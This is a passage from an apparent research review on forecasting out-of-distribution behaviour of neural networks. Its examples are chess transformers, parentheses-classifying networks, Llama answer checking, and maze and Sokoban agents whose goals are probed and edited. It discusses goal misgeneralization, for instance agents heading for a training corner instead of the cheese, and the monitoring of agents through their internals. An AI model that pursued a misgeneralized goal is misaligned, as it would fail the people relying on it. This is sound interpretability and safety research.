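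The fitted goal "win the game" predicts most of this network's play, but it can fail when the network is winning. The network rates any move that leads to a forced win at nearly 100%, so in a winning position it rates many moves about equally. Because it has no record of its earlier moves, it may switch between winning plans without completing any of them, sometimes until the game is drawn. An observer would expect this from knowing how the network chooses its moves, but not from knowing only that it plays to win. Ruoss and colleagues avoided the problem by letting Stockfish decide between the top moves in such positions.

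Ruoss and colleagues' tests of legality also show that a policy's competence may not extend past what its training required. In normal play, the program lets the network choose only among legal moves. When a network trained on ratings could choose from all possible moves, the one it rated highest was legal in only 0.5% of test positions. Its training had never included an illegal move, so its ratings for such moves were arbitrary. A network trained to output the best move directly, which required distinguishing that move from all others, chose a legal one in 99.5% of positions.

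### Unusual positions and other variants

In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorized openings useless. A smaller network from Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would score about one point in twenty games against a player rated 2054. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the shift was too large for their networks to handle.

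Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked in more detail at what carries over. They trained a network of similar size to output Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than a game starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested it on positions of the kinds they had removed and on others that ordinary play can't produce. The last row of the table shows the most extreme test, in which White has between 3 and 15 knights and between 2 and 4 rooks.

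| Positions | Legal moves | Same best move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.50% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.30% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops | 99.60% | 67.70% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.20% | 30.49% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.60% | 30.60% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% |
| Many white knights and rooks | 90.20% | 2.00% |

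The network almost always obeyed the rules, but the quality of its moves fell much more than its rate of legal moves. The puzzle column is more reliable evidence than the starting-position column, because a puzzle usually has only one good move. A starting position has many, so a network may play well without choosing the move Stockfish ranks highest. But the number of good moves can't explain such a large loss of quality in the last row, and Mészáros and colleagues treat that test as a failure to adapt.

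In whole games, the network's loss of strength in Chess960 depended on its opponents. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was about the same in ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas human players also lose the benefit of memorized openings.

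Their hardest variant was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network chose legal moves 95.96% of the time but finished last against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports chess variants. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Checkmate had been the way to win in all its training games. As Black in Horde, it could not checkmate White, but it still made captures that helped it.

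Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, attribute the weakness in Chess960 to memorized patterns. They trained probes on the activations of the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues to detect human chess concepts, such as a knight outpost, a square where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. Probes trained on ordinary positions detected knight outposts with 83.60% accuracy on such positions and 72.36% in Chess960. The drop may only reflect the probes' training on ordinary positions. Probes trained on Chess960 positions did no better, but they had only 40 examples of each concept. These probe results don't show whether the network uses the concepts to choose its moves.

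General-purpose language models degrade much more sharply. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked them for a single move in well-known positions and in positions with pieces placed at random. At the lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions and 51.6% of the random ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. More reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-5 considerably, but its moves in random positions were still much worse than its moves in familiar ones.

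Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that random positions may also be harder, so the decline in move quality is difficult to interpret. The illegal moves are clearer evidence because the rules are the same in every position. The chess program Leela made no illegal moves in the same test, but this is weak evidence about its network because chess programs normally generate the list of legal moves themselves.

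### Are these policies heuristic?

These results show that an observer can sometimes predict how a policy will generalize without identifying a goal inside it. The policies may still have such goals. Brown and Young did not examine their agents' internals, so the agents may be following rules, planning routes to valued objects or doing something in between.

The experiment's design makes it plausible that the agents followed rules. Each network saw one image at a time, with no memory of earlier steps, and only about a fifth of the squares in each maze were walls, so moving toward an attractive object would often have been enough to reach it. But Brown and Young recorded only which object each agent reached, not its route. Blocking the direct path to the preferred object, as the barrier did in the corridor, would better test whether the agents plan.

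The chess networks are even harder to classify. The policy of Ruoss and colleagues compares all available moves by their predicted chance of winning, which is a simple form of explicit optimization even though it never looks past the current move. The term "searchless" describes the program around the network, and the network itself may do something like search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might carry out one step of search in each layer, and their networks improved with depth up to about 16 layers. Lomasov and colleagues also cite evidence that chess networks learn to look ahead internally.

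The network of Mészáros and colleagues is a better candidate for a heuristic policy, since it outputs a move directly. Even there, knowledge of the rules carried over much better than strategy, perhaps because the rules for each piece are the same on any board, while a good plan depends on the whole position. The network's four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles fit this explanation. All involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king, so recognizing the mistake requires considering the opponent's possible replies.

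Horde also shows that an explicit goal doesn't guarantee better generalization. Ordinary Stockfish can't play the variant because it searches for checkmate, while the network played it legally but badly. White has no king in Horde, so the goal "checkmate the king", fitted to the network's earlier games, would have given no prediction of its play as Black. A rule such as "capture undefended pieces" would have predicted some of its moves.

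## Forecasting behavior on new inputs from a network's internals

Forecasts based on training history, like Brown and Young's, can't distinguish networks that differ only in their random seed, even though such networks can behave very differently. In one case, when Li and colleagues changed only the starting parameters or the order of the training data, the network's score on unfamiliar strings shifted by more than 90 percentage points. Forecasts need evidence from the networks themselves to tell them apart.

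Li and colleagues tried to use a network's attention on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a language model would answer an altered question correctly. Both teams found useful predictors, but they disagree about whether a feature the network doesn't use can predict its behavior.

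### Three rules for parentheses

Two rules fit all the strings that Li and colleagues used in training. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The string `())(` has two of each, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because its third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no opening one to match.

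Some networks followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest.

| String | Seen in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `(()(` | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `))()` | Training | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | Test | Accept | Reject | Accept |
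| `))((` | Test | Accept | Reject | Reject |

No successful network can have relied on the first-symbol rule in training, because the rule accepts about half of the unacceptable training strings (second row), whereas these networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly.

Li and colleagues scored each network by the share of test strings it rejected, so a perfect counter scores 0% and a perfect nester 100%. The 18 first-symbol networks scored about 55% because their rule rejects strings that begin with a closing parenthesis. Half of all strings with equal counts begin that way, and removing the properly nested ones, which all begin with an opening parenthesis, raises the share to about 55% for strings of 20 symbols. The 18 networks also agreed with one another on almost every string, which they would not do if they were guessing.

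All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay followed the counting rule. Many of these networks also scored about 55% at some point during training, as if they had passed through the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a mechanism that was useful early in training, and that the network later learned to override it on familiar strings but not on others. They could check individual answers only at five saved points in training, so the evidence that networks passed through the first-symbol rule is weaker than the evidence for their final behavior.

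The first-symbol rule is a heuristic that generalizes systematically but leaves no trace in training behavior. An observer who fitted a rule to the network's answers on familiar strings would have wrongly chosen counting or nesting.

Li and colleagues take the grouping of networks around these rules as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. The deeper networks fit that description less well. Three-layer networks had a wide range of scores, and only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string.

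### Reading the rule from attention

These networks output their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues recorded each head's attention from that marker to every earlier position. They call a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation.

An attention head tracks violations on a string if a single cutoff separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all other positions. Li and colleagues looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions. Only the nesting rule uses information about where nesting breaks down, since the counting rule needs only the totals. This gives a reason to expect such heads in networks that follow the nesting rule, even before testing the networks on unfamiliar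 strings.

Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had a tracking head, so the other 32% reached the nesting behavior in some other way. The 96% is weaker evidence for two-layer networks, because only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings. Three-layer networks are a better test, and among them too, those with tracking heads scored higher. In every combination of depth and weight decay that produced mixed behavior, the median network without a tracking head scored at or below the bottom quartile of the networks with one.

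The comparison with forecasts from training settings calls for similar caution, because part of the head's drop from 0.85 on networks held out at random to 0.73 on unfamiliar settings probably reflects the loss of easy cases. The networks held out at random included one-layer networks, which are easy to forecast because they never have tracking heads and never follow the nesting rule. The test on unfamiliar settings excluded them, because Li and colleagues could score a setting only if some of its networks followed the rule and others didn't.

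The general attention statistics, which did slightly better than the head, don't use the idea of nesting. They are 15 numbers that summarize where each network's attention falls, and a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, made forecasts from them. The random forest had to learn from 150 networks whose behavior on the test strings was already known, whereas the head rule needed only an investigator who already had the nesting rule in mind.

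### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Tracking heads are either violation-detecting or sign-matching. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Every test string ends with equal counts, so its last position is not a violation, and a sign-matching head should attend more to the non-violating positions. Of the networks with tracking heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

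Flattening the attention of every head at once made networks with violation-detecting heads reject fewer test strings and networks with sign-matching heads reject more. Flattening one head at a time had similar but weaker effects, and the difference between the two types of network also held when each head's attention was replaced with its average pattern.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for why sign-matching heads appear alongside a rule that they weaken. The heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may work on familiar strings and malfunction on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues reject the idea that these heads are leftovers like the first-symbol mechanism, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers but made sign-matching heads more common.

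This contrast between the two types appears only when Li and colleagues sort the heads by what they do on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the test strings. When the team sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, the only information the forecast uses, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. The suppressing heads show that a feature can predict a rule without supporting it, but not that the forecast as a whole depended on such features.

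The switching also means that a label for an internal variable may not stay accurate on new inputs. A description of one of these heads that was correct on familiar strings would have been wrong on the test strings, although the head's presence still predicted the right behavior.

Ablation tests have the same weakness. Across the networks, the effect of flattening attention was only weakly correlated (0.24) between familiar strings and test strings. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. They conclude that when ablating a mechanism doesn't change a network's behavior, this is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

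### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are the same word in every training sentence.

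Turning "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question by moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

The predictor was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. Li and colleagues report that 76% of the models with the head favored the main-clause rule on new sentences, and that 85% of the models that favored this rule had the head. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with the head and about 8 of the 20 without it. Using the head to predict which rule each model favored would then be right for about 57 models, compared with about 53 for predicting the main-clause rule every time.

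The gain is small, but a forecast based on training settings would have gained nothing, because all 79 models had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The head scored 0.76 at ranking the models, where chance is 0.5.

Familiar sentences alone can't justify the name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", which Li and colleagues give the head. In those sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it could serve either the main-clause rule or a rule based on the first auxiliary. Only the models' behavior on new sentences could show which rule the head goes with. Removing these heads changed the models' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average and didn't affect their accuracy on familiar sentences.

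### Checking a language model's answers from the inside

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. These were picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, saying whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The team altered each task in two ways that should not change how to solve it, for example by replacing American names with Chinese ones. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

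The aim was to predict which answers would be correct, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC-ROC, which Li and colleagues also used. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Both of Huang and colleagues' methods start from a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, which they took from earlier interpretability research. For the names task, the hypothesis is that the model first works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then produces the name in that position. To locate this position variable, they search for a part of the activations that, when copied from one familiar sentence into another, changes the model's answer to the name in the copied position.

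Counterfactual simulation then uses the variable to check a new answer. Suppose the model correctly completes the familiar sentence "Then, Ann and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to" with "Ann". A new sentence has two Chinese names, and the second is not repeated. The investigator runs the model on the new sentence, records the position variable and copies it into the run on the familiar sentence. If the model correctly computed "second" from the new sentence, its answer to the familiar one should switch from Ann to Bob.

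The investigator repeats this with *k* familiar sentences, and the score for the new answer is

(number of runs that give the answer the hypothesis predicts) / *k*.

With 20 familiar sentences, 19 correct switches give a score of 0.95, and 11 give 0.55. Using many familiar sentences averages out the effect of their names, places and other details, so the score estimates how reliably the variable alone determines the answer.

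The expected position can come from the new sentence or from the model's own answer to it. If it comes from the sentence, the method uses the correct answer. A short program could also find the unrepeated name without access to the model. The names task is therefore better evidence that the method works than that it is needed for that task.

Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear probe to distinguish the possible values of the same variable, using only familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. The score for a new input is the probability that the probe gives to the most likely value. If the probe gives 0.97 to "second", the model has probably represented the position clearly. If it gives 0.55, the variable lies close to the boundary between two values, and the answer is suspect. Value probing needs no examples of mistakes, unlike a probe trained to recognize correct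 answers.

### Forecasts on altered questions

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 altered tests, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. The main competing method used the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. Huang and colleagues computed confidence in four ways, and the table gives the best result for each of seven tests.

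| Task | What changed | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Price in a range | Currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city | Language of the labels | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city | Example cities all in one country | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice | Extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
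| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Confidence did clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages, and it trailed on the reworded prompt by less than the variation between repeated runs. It also did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on unaltered multiple-choice questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues explain that these questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the hypothesis covers only a small part of how the model answers them.

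The advantage of using the network's internals grew with the size of the change in inputs. In the cities task, the prompt first shows two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell by one percentage point, and confidence (0.933) and counterfactual simulation (0.932) scored about the same. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell much further, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

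Some of that advantage comes from knowledge of the task. The figures for the currency symbol and the reworded prompt are for a version of the method that uses purpose-written rules to extract the answer from the model's text. A more general version, which compares only the first words of the output, scored 0.624 and 0.655 on those two tests, below the best confidence scores. Confidence requires no hypothesis about the task and no reruns of the model. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computing.

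### Does the network have to use the feature?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably predict its behavior. On familiar inputs, they found many places in the network where a probe could predict correctness. Few of these probes still worked after the inputs changed, and those that did were in the places where interventions altered the answer. In the names task, the score of a probe on activations outside the position variable fell from 0.737 to 0.541 when the names became Chinese. The score of a probe on the position variable itself fell from 0.914 to 0.806.

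Their results don't fully support the word "only". When they reworded the names task, the probe outside the position variable scored 0.749, higher than the 0.665 of the probe on it. A feature also doesn't necessarily predict correctness just because the model uses it. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

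By contrast, Li and colleagues treat nesting as part of a scientific model of the network. They consider the model good enough if it predicts, whether or not the network implements it. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing a gene.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each team was predicting.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
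|---|---|---|
| What they forecast | Which rule an untested network will follow | Whether one model's answer to one input is correct |
| What the predictor uses | Attention on familiar inputs | Activations on the altered input itself |
| What they fitted it to | 150 tested networks, or nothing in the case of the head rule | The same model's familiar inputs |
| Rival forecast | Depth, width and weight decay | Confidence, and probes on other activations |

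Across a population of networks, the same training process can produce both a rule and a side effect of learning it. The side effect predicts the rule in any network from that population, even if it does nothing to carry out the rule or interferes with it. This prediction should be less reliable for networks from a different population.

Within a single network, a feature that merely correlates with right answers on familiar inputs may stop doing so when the inputs change. A variable that the network computes on its way to the answer is more likely to stay correlated, because the network still does that computation. So both teams can be right about their own problem, and neither ran the other's test. Their findings would conflict only if someone showed that features without a causal role also predict better for a single network under changed inputs, or that they fail across networks.

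Li and colleagues' weak correlation of 0.24 poses a problem for Huang and colleagues' approach, which finds its variables by intervening on familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem by taking the variable's value from the altered input. But it then inserts that value into a run on a familiar input, so it tests whether the model computed the variable correctly but could miss a failure in how later layers would use it on the altered input.

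Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, treat successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding. They regard a predictor that explains nothing as an opaque success. Such a predictor is still useful to someone who only wants to know what a network will do, as long as there is some way to tell when it will stop working. A causal explanation can help with this by identifying which parts of the computation have to stay intact for the prediction to hold. Naomi Saphra is an author of both *Position* and Li and colleagues' study.

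### Related forecasts from circuits

Other researchers have used internal measurements to influence which rule a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) returned to the parentheses task and estimated how each training string affects the local learning coefficients of the counting and nesting solutions. The coefficient measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's parameters. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, Bayesian theory favors the one with the lower coefficient. Strings such as `(())))`, which would be properly nested without the last two symbols, raise the coefficient for nesting.

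Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on data with more strings of this kind, and all of them learned to count. On average, they rejected 0.4% of test strings, compared with 31% after ordinary training. A second set of added strings, intended to favor nesting, raised the average share rejected to 49.7%, though the coefficients did not change as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The counting and nesting rules classify all the added strings identically, so the networks' labels alone would give no reason to expect either effect.

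In image recognition, several teams have forecast accuracy from circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular output. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a circuit for each class of image in different styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations. They prove that the score recovers the true ranking of networks, but the proof assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores, an assumption they support with experiments.

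*Inside-Out* (2026) proposes two circuit-based measures for vision transformers, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards. They correlated with performance better than existing output-based measures, by an average of 11.0% and 45.3% respectively.

A language model's circuits can also vary within a single task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared the connections that Google's Gemma-2-2b relies on for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in the number of digits in each operand. The model relied on different connections depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Its accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points, although the sums are the same. Sun interprets this as a sign that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

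### From rules and answers to goals

None of these studies is about an agent's goals, but Li and colleagues studied a problem of the same form. Networks that behave alike in training follow different rules in new conditions, and internal evidence from familiar inputs helps to tell them apart. The counting and nesting rules could stand for two goals that coincide in training, such as reaching a lamp and reaching the end of a corridor. If the analogy holds, an investigator would need to know the candidate goals in advance or have a population of similar agents already tested in the new conditions.

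But a rule for classifying strings gives one answer per string, while a goal has to guide a series of actions. Consistent preferences, like those Brown and Young found in maze agents, would make the analogy closer, but they wouldn't show that the agents plan.

Huang and colleagues' methods are harder to apply because they detect cases where a model fails to carry out a known procedure. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal carries out its procedure competently, so the relevant variable may look normal. In Koch and colleagues' training mazes, the cheese is always in one corner, so an investigator trying to locate a "position of the cheese" variable by swapping its value between two mazes would find only one value to swap. In Shah and colleagues' task with the spheres, the correct order varies, but an expert partner follows it, so swapping activations between runs with such a partner would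 give the same result whether the agent was tracking the order or the partner.

Counterfactual simulation could still help once conditions have changed, because it examines the network while the network processes the new input. This makes it a way to monitor the network rather than to forecast its behavior from training data. It might show which object an agent is heading for before the agent gets there, but a developer can't use it before deployment to predict which objects the agent will prefer.

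Neither study compares a forecast from internals with one from a goal fitted to behavior. Li and colleagues compared theirs with a forecast from training settings, and Huang and colleagues compared theirs with one from the model's confidence, which is behavioral evidence about correctness rather than goals. Koch and colleagues' wall test in CoinRun does make this kind of comparison, and a rule fitted to behavior did better than the values read from the critic. But the test used only one reading of the internals, taken from a part of the network that doesn't choose the actions.

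A stronger test would start with many agents, like Brown and Young's, whose training fits several goals. One forecaster would examine the agents' activations in the training mazes. The other would get their training histories and a full record of their behavior in training, including errors and hesitations. Both would commit to their predictions before anyone ran the agents in the changed mazes.

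## Finding and altering goals and plans inside trained agents

Researchers have also found internal variables related to what an agent is doing in three agents that choose a series of actions in pursuit of something: a maze agent that looks for cheese, a game-playing agent that pushes boxes, and a language model that crosses a grid. Such a variable may encode a goal, a plan or a fact about the surroundings, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

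### Goals, plans and beliefs

The lamp planner in the corridor example needs a belief about where the lamp is, a goal of reaching it, and a plan, the series of steps it has worked out for getting there. Suppose the lamp is at the right end and an investigator overwrites one of these three.

| What the investigator overwrites | What the lamp planner does | What reading the variable helps to forecast |
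|---|---|---|
| Belief, so that the lamp seems to be at the left end | Walks to the left end | Mistakes about its surroundings |
| Plan, so that the route uses the side passage | Reaches the lamp by a longer route | The next steps in this run |
| Goal, so that it seeks a window instead | Walks to the window, wherever that is | Where it will head in other corridors |

The planner works out a new plan for each corridor, so a plan that an investigator reads during training doesn't show what the agent will do in a corridor it enters later. The investigator would have to put the agent in the new corridor and read its new plan before it moved, which could give an overseer a few steps' warning. A forecast made before the agent meets the new conditions has to rely on the agent's goal and what the agent will believe when it gets there.

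Edits to different variables can produce the same behavior. The planner would walk left if the investigator changed either its belief about the lamp or its goal to "reach the left end". Comparing the edit with a real change in the surroundings, such as moving or hiding the lamp, can help the investigator tell which variable they have found.

### Where the maze agent encodes the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of 15 maze networks that Koch and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese could appear only in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the upper right corner, but in the tests it could appear anywhere in the maze.

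The network processes an image of the maze in 15 convolutional layers, each of which computes its values from small patches of the layer before. About halfway through, the activations still form 128 rough maps of the maze, called channels, each with 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels as they moved the cheese around. In 11 of them, high activations appeared where the cheese was and moved with it.

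To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze and replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They checked the agent's most likely move at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed this move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. The agent's choice therefore depends on these channels, mainly but not only through the position of the cheese.

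The contrast was smaller on another measure. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by about half a percent in both cases. In an earlier blog post with the same title, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) write that Turner had expected a stronger result if the channels tracked only the cheese.

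Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per move, and an agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.7 has less than a 3% chance of making ten in a row.

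The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the upper right corner. In a comment on the blog post, Turner guessed that they would succeed about half the time for squares in the upper left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for squares in the lower right. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

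### A goal or a belief?

A reader of the blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Another of the team's experiments mostly supports the reader's interpretation. The team recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations throughout the maze, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. In many mazes it behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese, although in a few it did not.

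Adding the cheese vector, however, had no effect. This makes sense if the vector marks the presence of cheese in a particular place, because an agent that already detects the cheese gains nothing from a second marker. If the vector had encoded how much the agent values cheese, adding it should have made the agent go to the cheese more often. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

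Turner replied that a motivation must ultimately consist of ordinary computations, and that he would count as a motivation anything that draws the agent to wherever the cheese is. By this definition, changing the agent's belief about the cheese is one way of changing its motivation. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans.

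Channel 55 indicates where the cheese is, which an observer can already see by looking at the maze. Forecasting the agent's behavior requires knowing whether it will go to the cheese or to the corner, and the cheese's position doesn't show that.

The team came closer to finding a goal with a second vector. They altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme upper right, and took the difference between the activations for the altered maze and the original. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the upper right, and Mini and colleagues suspect that it raises the priority of going there. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, so the vector doesn't adjust that priority in both directions. They did not identify a variable that weighs the cheese against the corner. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later post that extends the work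 to mazes with several targets, attributes the choice to what it calls spatial gating. Regions of strongly negative activation mark areas of interest, and they become much more positive as the agent collects the objects.

### Predicting when the maze agent ignores the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the unedited agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the block where it appeared in training, so that the agent faced a real choice. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so an observer who had fitted the goal "reach the cheese" to its training behavior would have predicted the outcome correctly that often.

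Turner pointed out in the comments that the alternative goal, "go to the corner", does not fit this agent's training, because an agent that reached the corner block still had to find the cheese in it. He argued that the network had learned several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others, rather than a single goal that earned the most reward in training. That description may still be too simple, since in some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

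Mini and colleagues next fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three measures was larger. On mazes held out from the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Dropping it from the regression lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

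The third distance is the most interesting, because an agent that planned the quickest route to its reward would be influenced only by the number of steps. Mini and colleagues interpret its effect as a sign that cheese that looks close triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is modest. They fitted the same regression to 13 networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes. Greater values of the first two distances reduced the chance of reaching the cheese in all 13 networks, while greater values of the third reduced it in nine, had no effect in three and increased it in one.

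Mini and colleagues fitted the regression to the agent's choices in the changed mazes, so although it uses nothing from inside the network, it isn't a forecast from training behavior. Before publishing the results, Turner, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), described how the network had been trained and asked readers to predict its behavior. One reader, who had already discussed the results with the team, expected the agent to head for the upper right unless the cheese was within about five squares. Another also expected a distance threshold beyond which the agent would go to the corner. Both were right that the agent would switch between the cheese and the corner and that distance would matter, but neither singled out the distance from the cheese to the corner when describing how the agent would generalize.

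Before the project began, Turner's team had also predicted that straight-line distance would matter even after allowing for the number of steps. They based this on shard theory, Turner's view that reinforcement learning produces several drives, each strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. So the successful advance forecasts came from reasoning about the training, not from the network's activations. The team identified the 11 channels by watching them in mazes where the cheese had already been moved, and Turner admits he recorded no prediction before first editing channel 55.

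Knowing the channels did make it possible to predict the effects of edits. A record of the unedited agent's behavior, however long, could not show that changing one particular number would send the agent to another part of the maze.

### An agent that plans its moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays it on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network with memory that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It goes through three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

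Bush and colleagues expected that if the agent plans, it would record what is going to happen at each square. They looked for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Bush and colleagues could label a square only after an episode had ended, because both labels describe what the agent did later. Each of the network's three layers has 32 activations for each square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict each label for a square from only that square's 32 activations in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network had computed something that the probes could not compute from the board alone.

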